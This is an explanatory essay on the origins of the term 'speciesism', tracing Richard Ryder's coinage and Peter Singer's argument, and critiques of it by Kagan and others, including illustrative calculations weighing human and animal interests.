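# The origins of the concept of speciesism: Richard Ryder, Peter Singer and the debate they began

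## Where did the word "speciesism" come from, and what did Ryder mean by it?

Speciesism means giving the interests of some beings more weight than the equal interests of others because of their species. Someone who thinks that a dog's toothache matters less than an equally bad human toothache, simply because the dog is a dog, is a speciesist. Richard Ryder, an English psychologist, coined the word in Oxford in 1970. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in his book *Animal Liberation* (1975), and philosophers have argued ever since over whether speciesism is a prejudice, like racism, or a reasonable attitude for humans. This definition leaves the question open. Some authors add "unjustified" to it, which makes speciesism wrong by definition, so a different term is needed to debate whether giving more weight to some interests because of species is justified.

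A being has an interest in whatever is good for it, and two interests are equal when they matter equally to the well-being of those who have them. A mouse has an interest in staying out of a fire, but a stone has no interests because nothing is good or bad for it. Ryder and Singer both draw the line at sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Moral status, another common term in this debate, is how much a being, or its interests, counts morally *for its own sake*. A car has no moral status, although scratching one wrongs its owner. Hopster (2022), in *Science and Speciesism*, a history of the debate, describes much of the Western tradition as treating animals rather like that car, as mattering only because of humans, if at all.

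Jeremy Bentham, the founder of English utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone it affects), had objected long before Ryder. In a footnote of 1789, he observed that the French had already stopped treating black skin as a reason to abandon a person to a tormentor. He hoped people would one day see that the number of a creature's legs, or the hairiness of its skin, is no better a reason. He also rejected reason and speech as the dividing line, since a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. The question that mattered to him was "Can they suffer?"

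That footnote already contains the comparisons with race and with infants and the appeal to suffering, but Bentham drew rather mild conclusions from it. In *Against Animal Liberation*, Villanueva points out that Bentham accepted both meat-eating and vivisection (experiments on live animals), and writes of a "Bentham myth" that makes him sound more revolutionary than he was. Other early writers also discussed animal rights. In *Philosophising about the rights of animals*, a letter to a newspaper, Ryder traced the idea back two hundred years to writers such as Thomas Young. But before 1970 nobody had a single noun, built like "racism", with which to accuse someone.

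### How Ryder came to the word

Ryder had experimented on animals in university laboratories in Britain and the United States before he worked as a clinical psychologist at the Warneford, a psychiatric hospital in Oxford. According to the historian Robert Garner in *The Oxford Group*, Ryder wrote a letter to the Daily Telegraph in the spring of 1969 while waiting there for some late patients. The letter said that humans and animals are alike enough to deserve more equal ethical regard. Readers' replies were mixed, and he wrote two more letters.

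Brigid Brophy, a well-known novelist who had published an article on animal rights in the Sunday Times in 1965, saw the letters and contacted Ryder about a month later. She already knew Roslind and Stanley Godlovitch and John Harris, young philosophers at Oxford who were putting together a book of essays on the treatment of animals. Within weeks Ryder had met them at the Godlovitches' flat, and they asked him for a chapter on experiments. Ryder later named this circle the Oxford Group. Garner counts ten core members, most of them postgraduate philosophy students. Ryder was a little older than the rest and the only one with no tie to the university, either directly or through a spouse.

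Ryder thought of the word in the bath. He later said he had been brooding on how the 1960s revolts against racism, sexism and class prejudice had ignored animals. Ryder and Garner both place the bath at the Old Manor in Sunningwell, a village near Oxford. Oliver, who worked in Ryder's archive, puts it on Ryder's Dorset estate in *Animal-Beings/Animal-Things*, probably by mistake. Ryder then had a leaflet of about 400 words, titled *Speciesism*, printed privately and handed it out around Oxford to protest against animal experiments.

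### The arguments of the leaflet

In *Speciesism*, a short account of the word's history, Ryder (2020) repeats several of the leaflet's arguments. In one, he notes that biologists since Darwin have agreed that there is no "magical" essential difference between humans and other animals, and asks why people then draw an almost total moral distinction. He reasoned that since all organisms lie on one physical continuum, they also belong on one moral continuum.

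This does not follow as it stands, because the premise is about bodies and the conclusion is about morals. Ryder needs a principle to connect them, perhaps that beings whose biology differs only by degree can differ only by degree in moral status. Even that would not give him all he wants, since somebody could accept it and still put humans at the top, chimpanzees some way down and mice close to the bottom. "All organisms" also includes grass and bacteria, which Ryder surely did not mean to protect. To exclude them he has to bring in sentience, and his case then rests on sentience and hardly at all on Darwin. Continuity does remove one old defence of the sharp line, the belief that God made humans separately and gave souls only to them. In *Sentientism* in 1993, Ryder wrote more cautiously that biological kinship "could entail moral kinship".

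His next target was the concept of species. Like "race", he wrote, the word has no precise definition. Lions and tigers can interbreed. Scientists might soon manage to mate a gorilla with a professor of biology, and would the "hairy offspring" live in a cage or a cradle? (In 1993 he still knew of no attested cross between a human and another ape.)

The joke is good, but the general principle behind it is bad, because plenty of vague distinctions matter. Nobody can name the moment a child becomes an adult, yet it makes sense to let adults sign contracts and to stop small children from doing so. The hybrid is more useful as a test of what people care about. If species alone settled how to treat a creature, a nurse holding the hybrid baby would have to know its species before she knew how much its crying mattered. Most people would decide by looking at the baby. A determined speciesist can reply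 that half human is human enough, so this argument is not conclusive, but it is better than the one from vagueness.

Ryder made a similar argument about Neanderthals, which he took to be a separate species. He noted that most archaeologists believed they buried their dead ritually and had larger brains than ours. If the Abominable Snowman turned out to be the last Neanderthal, would we give him a seat at the United Nations or implant electrodes in his brain? Anyone who objects to the electrodes accepts that belonging to another species is not enough to justify experimenting on a creature.

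The Snowman example counts against using species as the dividing line, and is probably the best thing in the leaflet. But it doesn't rule out intelligence as an alternative to suffering. Ryder's Snowman has a huge brain and buries his dead, and a reader may well think he should be safe for those reasons, which would not protect mice. Ryder had seen this problem by 2020, when he imagined highly intelligent, autonomous aliens and asked whether intelligence or autonomy should affect moral status any more than species does. He answered that suffering is the essential feature, but gave little argument for this in that account.

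The leaflet also challenged the defenders of painful experiments, in a passage quoted in *Richard D. Ryder*, a collection of his quotations. Ryder allowed them only two arguments. The first was that the advancement of knowledge justifies all evils, to which he replied only "well does it?" The second was that the benefits to our own species justify mistreating others. He accepted that this might be "a fairly strong argument" where the risk of suffering is minimal and the chance of helping applied medicine is great, a concession that later retellings tend to omit. But he held that it was "still just 'speciesism'", and therefore selfish and emotional rather than reasoned.

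The concession is hard to reconcile with the charge. If an experiment would slightly discomfort ten mice and very likely spare thousands of people a painful disease, one could approve of it without favouring any species, by counting a mouse's discomfort exactly as much as an equal human discomfort and judging that the benefit outweighs the harm. The experimenter is speciesist only if they would refuse to do the same thing, for the same benefit, to a human who would suffer no more. "Selfish" is also an odd word for a researcher who hopes to cure strangers. Ryder's complaint is about partiality towards one's own group, and he could not have settled in 400 words whether that kind of partiality is always wrong.

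### The essay of 1971

The Godlovitches and Harris published their collection, *Animals, Men and Morals*, in London in 1971. Ryder's chapter, *Experiments on Animals*, is mostly evidence. British laboratories reported 797 experiments in 1885 and 5,418,929 in 1969, of which 4,743,609 took place without anaesthetic. Ryder allowed that not all of these were drastic and intensely painful operations, but said they often involved considerable suffering. He calculated that even if only one British experiment in a hundred caused pain on purpose, 50,000 animals a year would suffer, and he thought the true share was far higher. The chapter then gives many pages of cases from scientific journals. In one, a researcher dropped rats into tanks of water to time their drowning. In another, monkeys received electric shocks every twenty seconds in six-hour sessions and began to die of stomach ulcers after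 twenty-three days.

In the chapter, Ryder also compares speciesism with racism more carefully, in a passage that Hopster quotes. Ryder wrote that "race" and "species" are both vague terms that sort creatures largely by physical appearance. He noted that almost everyone had condoned racial discrimination two centuries earlier, whereas enlightened people now detested it, and suggested that they might one day abhor speciesism as well. He also argued, as the leaflet's appeal to Darwin had not, that if it is wrong to inflict suffering deliberately on innocent humans, logic requires us to say the same about innocent individuals of other species.

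This at least gives suffering the role the argument needs, but it still assumes that suffering is the *whole* of what makes the human case wrong, which an opponent can deny. The American philosopher Carl Cohen attacked the analogy itself in 1986, arguing that races do not differ in ways that affect their moral standing and that species obviously do. Hopster replies that critics of speciesism can accept differences between species, since they ask only for equal consideration of interests that are alike. That seems right as a reading of Singer. It also shows that the analogy can prove little on its own, because someone must first establish that the interests are alike and that nothing else matters.

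In the essay, Ryder also accused researchers of citing the similarities between animals and people when asked why their experiments tell us anything about people, but the differences when asked why the experiments are permissible. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a rat might have a liver like ours and still differ from us in some way that matters morally. The charge is much stronger against research on pain and fear, where the similarity that makes an experiment informative also makes it cruel. Reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, Singer gave the example of an experimenter who makes rats choose between starvation and electric shocks to see whether they develop ulcers. Such an experimenter presumably believes that a shock feels to a rat much as it does to us.

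Ryder also argued from both the similarities and the differences between species. He doubted the value of toxicity tests because species react so differently: animal tests had failed to reveal the dangers of thalidomide, and penicillin is highly toxic to guinea pigs.

### How the word reached Singer

Singer had arrived in Oxford in October 1969 as a graduate student. A year later he got talking to a Canadian student, Richard Keshen, after a lecture, and Keshen took him to lunch at Balliol College. Keshen asked whether the spaghetti sauce had meat in it, and chose a salad when he heard that it did. Singer asked why. On his website, Singer credits this lunch with introducing him to concerns about factory farming. According to Garner, the reasons Keshen gave him came from the Godlovitches, whom Singer met over the next two months. By April 1971 Singer was standing in Oxford's busiest shopping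 street with Keshen, Harris and two others, beside a stuffed felt calf and some papier-mâché hens in real battery cages.

Ryder's version of the story does not mention Keshen. In his 2020 account, Singer saw a second edition of the leaflet when it circulated around the Oxford colleges. This edition had illustrations and gave the name and address of David Wood, another member of the group. (The 1993 chapter differs slightly, in that both 1970 leaflets carried the same photograph of a chimpanzee dying of experimental syphilis.) Singer then reviewed *Animals, Men and Morals*, approached Ryder to learn more, and invited him to co-author *Animal Liberation*. Ryder says that he declined but gave Singer much of the research material he had used for his own book, *Victims of Science* (1975).

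Most of this is consistent, since Singer could easily have got his concern for animals from a lunch and the word from a leaflet. The dates are harder to reconcile. Ryder says Singer approached him after the review, which appeared in April 1973, whereas Hopster says Singer got in touch a few months after the leaflet. Garner reports regular conversations between the two men at the Old Manor, but doesn't date them or mention an offer of co-authorship. Hopster does mention the offer, but Ryder is the only first-hand witness to it among these sources.

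The accounts also differ over how central Ryder was. Garner counts him among the ten core members, while the abstract of Singer (1982), in *The Oxford Vegetarians*, names the philosophy students first and lists Ryder among "others in Oxford at the time". Nobody disputes that Ryder coined the word. Singer credited him with it in the 1973 review, remarking that it was "not euphonious" but made the analogy with racism neatly.

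That review ran under the heading "Animal Liberation". Thirty years later, Singer recalled in The New York Review of Books that the phrase had never appeared in the press before. The magazine then commissioned a book from him, *Animal Liberation*, which came out in 1975. In it, Singer used Ryder's word but supported it with his own argument. The Oxford English Dictionary added "speciesism" in 1985.

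### What Ryder meant by it

Singer's *Animal Liberation* defines speciesism as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Reference works often misattribute this definition to Ryder. Singer had earlier defined speciesism, in his 1973 review, as the belief that we may treat members of other species in ways that would be wrong with our own. That definition is too broad, since anyone who thinks it fine to keep a dog on a lead would count as speciesist. The later definition avoids this problem by referring to interests rather than treatment.

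Ryder's own usage is looser. In the broad sense he sets out in 2020, speciesism is the belief that the human species is inherently superior and so has rights or privileges that other sentient animals lack, and also the cruelty and discrimination that go with that belief. In the narrow sense, it covers such beliefs and behaviour only when they rest on the difference of species alone, as if that difference were a justification in itself. Ryder (2001), in *Why I ... believe the tide is turning against speciesism*, used the narrow sense and condemned speciesism as an "irrational prejudice" against animals "merely because" of their species.

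The two senses classify a very common opinion differently. Suppose someone thinks humans matter more than pigs because humans can reason and plan their lives, and would say the same of any creature with those abilities, including Neanderthals and aliens. This person is probably a speciesist in the broad sense, but is not one in the narrow sense, because species plays no part in the reasoning. An argument against relying on species alone therefore does not affect the opinion. Ryder has tended to blend the two senses. *Speciesism and Painism* (Ryder, 2023), which also presents his later moral theory, painism, begins with discrimination "merely because" animals belong to another species. The next sentence counts an apparent lack of rationality or intelligence among the irrelevant differences on which the prejudice rests.

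The dictionary's 1985 entry is closer to the broad sense. It describes discrimination against animals, or exploitation of them, by human beings who assume "mankind's superiority". Neither this definition nor Singer's wording, which mentions only a bias towards one's own species, covers a person who dotes on dogs but gives no thought to the equal suffering of pigs.

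## How does Singer's argument against speciesism work?

Singer's definition calls speciesism a prejudice, but a definition can't show that it is one. He gave his argument for that in *All Animals Are Equal* (1974), an essay of fourteen pages in the journal Philosophical Exchange, and reworked it a year later as the first chapter of *Animal Liberation*. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Humans differ in every capacity anyone might measure, including intelligence, strength, kindness and sensitivity to pain.
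2. So "all humans are equal" is false if we read it as a statement of fact.
3. Human equality must therefore be a rule about how to treat people.
4. The rule is equal consideration of interests: equal interests get equal weight, whoever has them.
5. A being has interests if it is sentient, and only if it is sentient.
6. So the rule covers every sentient being.
7. Racism and sexism are wrong because they break this rule, by giving more weight to the interests of one race or sex.
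8. Speciesism breaks it in the same way, so speciesism is wrong too.

### From human equality to equal consideration

People often defend racial equality by saying that the races have the same abilities on average. In *All Animals Are Equal*, an excerpt from a later edition of the chapter, Singer explains that he avoids this defence because it makes equality depend on the outcome of a scientific investigation. He quotes a letter in which Thomas Jefferson hoped that evidence would remove his doubts about the talents of black people, but added that their talents were no measure of their rights. Jefferson wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people's property or persons.

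That seems right, and it makes the first three steps hard to fault. But they don't establish which rule to adopt. A rule giving equal weight to the equal interests of all humans would also explain why Newton could not own his neighbours, and it would leave animals out.

One of Singer's two reasons for preferring the wider rule is that moral philosophers who disagree about much else accept some version of it. Bentham wanted each to count for one and none for more than one. R. M. Hare, who taught at Oxford when Singer studied there, held that a sincere moral judgment requires putting oneself in the place of everyone it affects. The American philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be.

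But Rawls thought that we owe justice only to those who have the concept of justice, with an exception for infants, as Singer (1980) himself points out in *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism*. Rawls therefore combined equality among humans with a much lower place for animals, so the agreement among these philosophers cannot justify Singer's move from the narrow rule to the wide one.

His other reason is better. In an abridged version of the essay, Singer (1986), in *All Animals Are Equal*, asks why greater intelligence should entitle humans to exploit animals if it does not entitle one human to use another. Anyone who prefers the narrow rule now has to say what is so special about being human. "They are not one of us" is what racists said, and Singer thinks it no better here. (The American philosopher Shelly Kagan later objected that this begs the question, meaning that it assumes in a premise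 what the argument is meant to prove.)

### Why sentience?

Step 5 contains two claims. One of them, that only sentient beings have interests, is open to dispute, since water is surely good for a tree. The comparison with a stone doesn't help, because a tree, unlike a stone, can flourish or wither. Leuven and Višak (2012), in *Ryder's Painism and His Criticism of Utilitarianism*, quote a better answer from the philosopher Nils Holtug: trees, like guided missiles, have no perspective from which anything could be good or bad for them.

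Whether trees have interests hardly matters to the case against speciesism. If they do, the rule covers more beings without excluding any animal. Singer needs the claim that sentience is *enough* for having interests, which is very plausible, since any being that can suffer has at least an interest in not suffering.

Singer's argument also depends on animals being sentient. In *Animal Liberation Now*, the 2023 revision of his book, he observes that nobody can see another person's pain, any more than an animal's. We infer other people's pain from their behaviour and from a nervous system like our own, and he argues that the same inference works for other vertebrates. One of his examples is an experiment in which T. C. Danbury's team at Bristol offered chickens two foods of different colours, one containing an anti-inflammatory drug. Lame birds chose more of the drugged food, and the more of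 it they ate, the less they limped.

Victoria Braithwaite's team found something similar in fish. After an injection of vinegar or bee venom into the lips, the fish breathed faster, rubbed their lips and ignored things they would normally react to. They returned to normal sooner when given morphine. A reflex might explain a limp or a rubbed lip, but it less easily explains why lame chickens prefer the drugged food. The evidence is strong for mammals and birds but more limited for fish, because scientists have tested only a few of the roughly 33,000 species.

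### The principle as a sum

Writing the principle as a weighted sum makes it easier to see what Singer and the speciesist disagree about. Suppose an act affects $n$ interests. Let $x_i$ be how much it helps interest $i$, with a minus sign if it does harm, and let $w_i$ be the weight that interest gets. The value of the act is then

$$V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

and the act is better than doing nothing if $V$ is above zero. Singer sets every $w_i$ to 1. The speciesist gives human interests a larger weight, say 2, and leaves the animals at 1.

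Suppose an experiment would cause 20 mice 10 units of pain each and would spare 5 people 30 units each, so the mice lose 200 units and the people gain 150. Singer's weights give $V = 150 - 200 = -50$, so the experiment should not go ahead, while the speciesist's weights give $V = 300 - 200 = 100$, so it should. The two agree about all the facts, including how much a mouse can feel, and disagree only about the weights. Any human weight above 4/3 reverses the verdict. Singer means this when he writes that speciesists let their own species' interests override the *greater* interests of others.

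Giving equal weight to human and animal interests does not rule out every animal experiment. If the same experiment would help 10 people, Singer's own sum would be $300 - 200 = 100$, and he should approve it.

Singer admits that comparisons of suffering between species will never be precise, but thinks they don't need to be. He argues that even if we protected animals only where human interests were clearly much less at stake than theirs, we would have to change our diet, our farming and much of our research. This conclusion doesn't depend on giving human and animal pain exactly equal weight. Someone who gives a pig's pain half the weight of a human's might still find it hard to defend confining the pig for life to produce bacon.

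Equal consideration requires giving like interests equal weight, but letting their total decide what to do requires something like utilitarianism. Someone could accept the equal weights and still hold that some acts are wrong whatever the total. Singer is a utilitarian, and he says that equal weight for like interests is the only principle of equality he holds. But Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who rejects Singer's conclusions, notes in *Utilitarianism and Animal Suffering* that Singer does not explicitly base the argument on utilitarianism, because he wants people of every theoretical persuasion to accept it.

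### Equal consideration is not equal treatment

In 1792 Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, and Thomas Taylor answered with an anonymous parody, *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. If her reasoning worked for women, Taylor suggested, it would work for dogs and horses too, which he took to be absurd. (Singer (2023), in *Wszystkie zwierzęta są równe*, a Polish translation of the revised chapter, grants that Taylor made some good points for animals along the way, with help from the ancient philosopher Porphyry.)

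Singer accepts the obvious objection that women can make rational decisions about voting and dogs cannot, but he thinks animals' interests count even if their rights differ from ours. A pig has no use for a right to vote, just as a man has no use for a right to an abortion, so there is no reason to give them those rights. Concern for children requires teaching them to read, whereas concern for pigs may require no more than leaving them with other pigs, enough food and room to move about.

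The same act can also hurt one being more than another. In *Animal Liberation*, Singer compares slapping a horse on the rump with slapping a baby equally hard. The horse barely notices and the baby cries, so slapping the baby is worse. But some harder blow, perhaps with a heavy stick, would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby, and Singer holds that this blow would be just as wrong if there were no good reason for it. Interests that go by the same name may also differ in size. The lecture notes *Peter Singer* give the example of a dog's interest in freedom and a human's.

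Intelligence can matter indirectly, by affecting how much a being suffers. If scientists kidnapped adults from public parks for painful experiments, Singer writes in *Animal Liberation*, everyone who enjoyed walking in parks would live in fear. Animals would not feel that dread beforehand, so researchers would have a reason unrelated to species to use them instead. But the same reason would apply equally to using human infants, who would not know what was coming either. A simpler mind can also increase suffering, because nobody can explain to a captured wild animal that its captors mean it no harm.

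### Killing

Equal consideration does not make all lives equally valuable. In a note to the essay, Singer says that he treats suffering as the clearer sign of speciesism because killing is more complicated. Killing most humans may be wrong partly because they know they exist over time and have plans for the future. A mouse presumably has no such plans, so killing a human takes more away. In the sum, the human death has a larger $x$, and the weights stay at 1.

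This view has a troubling implication for newborn babies, who have no plans either. According to the note, Michael Tooley, one of the philosophers behind the view, accepted that killing an infant is less serious than killing certain higher mammals. In *Animal Liberation*, Singer insists only that the right to life cannot stop exactly at the boundary of our species. A person can think it much worse to kill an adult human than a mouse without being a speciesist, as long as they would say the same of any two beings that differed in the same ways.

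Singer has a less clear objection to killing an animal that has had a good life. In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) discusses the Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen's remark that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, since there would otherwise be no pigs. In 1980 Singer conceded that there may sometimes be no direct utilitarian objection to eating certain kinds of animals. He added that this does not apply to anyone who buys meat from the usual commercial sources, and that people who kill animals for their taste tend to come to treat them as things.

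Singer's position had hardly changed by 2023. In Our Hen House's *Transcript for Episode 698, Interview with Peter Singer*, he explains that he concentrates on suffering because ending factory farming would already be an enormous gain. He was willing to believe that the conservative philosopher Roger Scruton, who apparently ate one of his own pigs, gave them good lives.

### The argument from marginal cases

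Singer uses what philosophers call the argument from marginal cases to answer the common objection that human interests count for more because humans reason, plan ahead and know right from wrong. He argues that no mental capacity separates all humans from all animals, because some humans have less of it than some animals. To Bentham's example of babies, he adds people with severe and permanent brain damage. If human interests counted for more because humans can reason, the interests of these humans would not get that extra weight.

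This argument shows only that two popular beliefs conflict. One is that the interests of humans count for more because humans can reason, and the other is that the interests of all humans count equally. A reader could keep the first and give up the second, in which case babies' interests would count for less and animals would gain nothing. Singer relies on his readers finding that intolerable, and nearly all of them do.

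Singer considers two ways to avoid this conclusion. The first is to say that every human has intrinsic dignity. Singer asks what gives this dignity to Hitler but not to any elephant, so a defender of this view must again look for a relevant difference. The second is to say that a baby matters because of what it will become. Singer replies that a fetus has the same potential, so anyone who says this must oppose abortion, but opponents of abortion can readily accept that. His stronger reply is that the argument from potential doesn't cover humans with irreversible brain damage.

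Singer also uses the argument to test scientists. Defenders of animal experiments used to ask whether their critics would let thousands die to spare one animal. Singer asks whether the experimenter would use an orphaned human infant if that were the only way to save many lives. He specifies an orphan to exclude the parents' grief, and remarks that this is more than fair, since laboratory animals are not orphans. Adult cats and mice are more aware of what happens to them than an infant is and, as far as anyone can tell, at least as sensitive to pain. An experimenter who would use the cat but not the infant is therefore favouring their own species.

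In the invented example, the test is to replace the 20 mice with 20 infants who would suffer just as much. Singer's total stays at −50. The speciesist's total falls from 100 with the mice to $300 - 400 = -100$ with the infants, because their suffering now gets double weight too. The speciesist's verdict therefore changes even though only the victims' species is different.

A scientist can also pass the test by being willing to use the infant, and Singer accepts this. He writes in *Animal Liberation* that an animal experiment is justifiable only if it is so important that using a brain-damaged human would be justifiable too, and he doesn't claim that no experiment could be that important. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject how he weighs interests. He is at least consistent, and he thinks very few actual experiments would pass the test.

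### Why Singer does not rely on rights

Activists often call *Animal Liberation* the bible of the animal rights movement, although its argument does not depend on animals having rights. Singer described his occasional references to rights as "a concession to popular rhetoric". Like Bentham, he thinks rights must be justified by their tendency to reduce suffering and increase happiness. If so, one may as well argue from suffering directly and avoid the dispute over who has rights and why.

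The American philosopher Tom Regan argued that utilitarianism gives no secure reason to be a vegetarian. A utilitarian would have to add up the pleasures of meat-eaters and the livelihoods of farmers before condemning factory farming, and Singer had not done so. Singer admitted that he had not done all the calculations, but he had described the suffering and tried to show that people lose little by giving up meat. Another critic guessed that the recipes at the back of the book were an essential part of the argument, and Singer agreed. He also accepted that a vegetarian of his sort could eat a lamb that a car had run over.

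I think Regan was right about the structure of the argument, but the practical threat is smaller than he suggests, because factory-farmed pigs suffer so much and the alternatives to bacon are so good.

A theory without rights cannot guarantee the individual protection, because a large enough benefit to others can always outweigh one victim's pain.

### Ryder's painism

Ryder had given Singer the word "speciesism" but rejected his way of adding up suffering. In painism, the theory Ryder named in 1990, pain covers every kind of suffering, and causing it is the only wrong. Like Singer, Ryder holds that a given amount of pain matters equally in a dog and in a human. He allows pains to be added up within one individual's life but not across individuals, because nobody feels the total. He thinks our main duty is to help whoever suffers most, the "Maximum Sufferer".

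Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an experiment would cause one mouse 100 units of pain and spare 1,000 people 1 unit each. Singer would subtract the mouse's pain from the total pain spared, which leaves $1{,}000 - 100 = 900$ units in favour of the experiment. Ryder would forbid it, because no single person is spared anything close to what the mouse suffers. He also objects to adding up the pleasure of a gang of sadists, since the total might outweigh their victim's agony.

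Painism does not always favour the animals. In the earlier example, each of the 20 mice suffers 10 units and each of the 5 people is spared 30. Singer rejects that experiment. Ryder compares 30 with 10 and might allow it, even with 20,000 mice, if 10 units counts as slight and brief pain. He would forbid it if the pain were severe, under a separate rule, which he calls "arbitrary but axiomatic", against causing severe pain without consent.

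Leuven and Višak object that if a broken leg is slightly worse than a broken arm, painism implies that we should prevent one broken leg rather than a million broken arms. Ryder refuses to add up the pains of different individuals because nobody feels the total. Leuven and Višak reply that utilitarians agree nobody feels it, but can still say that an outcome with more suffering is worse. This seems correct, since Ryder himself measures a pain by multiplying its intensity by its duration, even though nobody feels an hour of toothache all at once. He could answer that one person lives through the whole hour, but he would then have to explain why that matters so much.

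### What *Animal Liberation Now* changes

Singer told Our Hen House that the 2023 book leaves his ethical framework unchanged, and its first chapter does take the same steps in the same order, though some of the examples are new. Singer has dropped the comparison with men and abortion, and instead points out that young children, like dogs, cannot vote. This is an improvement, because nobody thinks a child's inability to vote makes the child's pain count for less. He also gives much more evidence about fish, and now counts octopuses, lobsters and crabs as sentient, but is unsure about insects.

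The definition of speciesism has changed more than the argument. Its primary form is now a bias in favour of one's own species "on the basis of species alone". A secondary form is giving more weight to the interests of some animals than to the similar interests of others. People who care about dogs but ignore pigs therefore now count as speciesists, which they did not under the 1975 wording. Like Ryder's narrow sense, the new wording does not cover people who favour humans because humans can reason, so Singer has to answer them with the argument from marginal cases.

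He doubts that many people think this way. In studies by the psychologist Lucius Caviola and his colleagues, 66 percent of participants chose to help a human over a chimpanzee even when the researchers told them that the chimpanzee had the more advanced mind. The typical mental capacity of a species also made no significant difference to whom people would help. Singer acknowledges that such findings concern people's motives and cannot show that there is no good reason to put humans first.

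## Did Kagan show that Singer's argument fails?

For decades Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, found Singer's case against speciesism convincing. *What's Wrong with Speciesism* (Kagan 2015) explains why he came to doubt it. It is the transcript of a lecture, according to BioEdge's *Peter Singer under fire, again*, and the Journal of Applied Philosophy printed it in 2016 with replies by Singer and others. Kagan argues only that Singer has given no good argument against counting human interests for more. He doesn't try to prove that they do count for more. He also doesn't defend factory farming, and his later essay *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* describes our treatment of animals as "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

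He has two objections. One concerns the word "prejudice". The other concerns the phrase "like interests", and it does far more damage.

### Is speciesism a prejudice?

Singer holds that "pain is pain", whoever feels it, and that only its intensity and duration matter. Kagan asks what the argument for this is. A speciesist can agree that a dog's toothache hurts exactly as much as a person's and still think the person's toothache matters more.

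Singer calls speciesism a prejudice, so Kagan proposes a test for prejudice. In a passage quoted in Ross's doctoral thesis, *Five Misguided Attempts to Defend Speciesism* (2020), Kagan writes that you are prejudiced if you hold a view on "evidence that you wouldn't otherwise consider adequate". Racists usually appeal to supposed differences in intelligence or character, and accept evidence for them that they would reject on any other subject. To a speciesist, it may simply seem true, without further argument, that human suffering matters more. Kagan thinks she is not prejudiced if she also trusts such intuitions on other moral questions.

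He adds that Singer relies on intuition too. Singer counts only the interests of sentient beings, but Kagan thinks a plant obviously has an interest in getting water. So Singer must believe that the line between sentient and non-sentient beings matters morally, and Kagan can think of nothing except intuition to support that belief. He asks why the speciesist may not also draw a line by intuition if Singer may.

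Kagan's test has a logical gap. He says that people are prejudiced *if* they hold a view on evidence they would otherwise reject. To clear the speciesist of prejudice, he needs to say that people are prejudiced *only* if they do this, which is much harder to believe. Ross borrows the example of the "pure racist" from the philosopher Gerald Lang. The pure racist makes no claims about anyone's intelligence but thinks black people's interests matter less simply because of their skin colour. If he also trusts his other moral intuitions, he passes Kagan's test.

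Kagan replies that real racists don't argue like this. But an account of prejudice ought to cover the pure racist even if nobody has ever met one. Ross also doubts that real speciesists are so different from real racists. Many start by saying that humans can reason or speak, and fall back on intuition only after someone points out that not all humans can.

Kagan could retreat to the more modest claim that an intuition is some evidence, and that Singer has not outweighed it. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, tries to outweigh it. He points out that speciesist intuitions are self-serving, since people benefit from having them whether or not they are true. Psychologists have also found that people with more speciesist attitudes tend to be more racist, sexist and homophobic. This is suggestive, but Hopster calls the evidence preliminary, and a correlation can't show that a belief is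 false. Nor does benefiting from a belief show that it is false, since most people also benefit from the belief that murder is wrong.

### Do plants have interests?

DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, thinks Kagan is too quick to attribute interests to his plant. You can damage a car or a painting, but you can't harm it, and DeGrazia suspects that the same is true of plants. Someone might answer that living things have a natural purpose, and that whatever serves it is in their interest. DeGrazia isn't sure that natural purposes exist. He adds that cars have purposes too, so by this reasoning a car would have an interest in an oil change.

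He also mentions a way to exclude plants without any special intuition about them. Some theories of well-being hold that only a being's mental states can make its life go better or worse. If the best theory is of this kind, nothing is good or bad for a plant.

In that case Singer ignores no interests when he leaves plants out, whereas the speciesist admits that a pig has an interest in avoiding pain and then discounts it. Lee (2022) develops this contrast in *Speciesism and Sentientism*. Almost everyone agrees that some animals have interests, but it is controversial whether anything without consciousness has them. Lee quotes Singer's own reply that plants and cars have no interests because they are not conscious. Lee also observes that two claims are not analogous merely because both rest on intuition, since otherwise all intuitive claims in philosophy would be analogous.

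Kagan could argue that we need intuitions to choose a theory of well-being. We probably do, but these would be intuitions about what is good for a being, and they would not justify discounting a good that both sides recognise. Even if plants do have interests, that is no reason to give pigs' interests less weight.

### Bad evidence or unequal consideration?

Singer (2016), in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, answers that Kagan has misconstrued his argument. Singer faults speciesists for giving equal interests unequal consideration, whatever their evidence. In a passage that Ross quotes, he asks what was wrong with the people who ran the slave trade and whipped their slaves. He thinks it would be bizarre to answer that they applied the wrong evidentiary standards to their beliefs about Africans, when the problem was that they did not care about Africans' interests.

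This seems right about slavery, and it makes Kagan's test largely irrelevant. Singer invited the misreading, since his 1975 definition begins with the words "a prejudice". Ross suggests that the two views may be compatible, with Kagan explaining how to recognise a prejudice and Singer explaining what makes acting on one so bad. But if the fault lies in unequal consideration, Singer's case depends entirely on the principle that equal interests deserve equal weight, and Kagan attacks that principle too.

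Samuel Director thinks Kagan was right that a speciesist need not be prejudiced, but argues for it differently. In *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, Director (2020) counts two people as epistemic peers on a question if they reason about it equally well, know the evidence and arguments equally well, and are equally sincere. Director takes prejudiced people to be irrational, dismissive of evidence and badly motivated. So nobody can consistently regard an opponent as both a peer and prejudiced.

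He then names 25 philosophers who defend speciesism or hold views that imply it, including Bernard Williams and Martha Nussbaum. It is implausible, he argues, that all of them reason worse, know less or are less sincere than their critics. (Kagan is on the list too, which is odd, because his article also argues that most of us are not speciesists at all.)

Director quotes the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition of peers, which requires them to be equally free from bias. So before calling the two sides peers about animals, we would have to know that the speciesists are no more biased than their critics, which is more or less what Director wants to prove. He considers the suspicion that speciesists are rationalising their own behaviour towards animals. He replies that philosophers in many debates want their conclusions to be true, and that Kagan changed sides after decades of agreeing with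 Singer. Kagan's change of sides is decent evidence about him, but not much evidence about the other 24.

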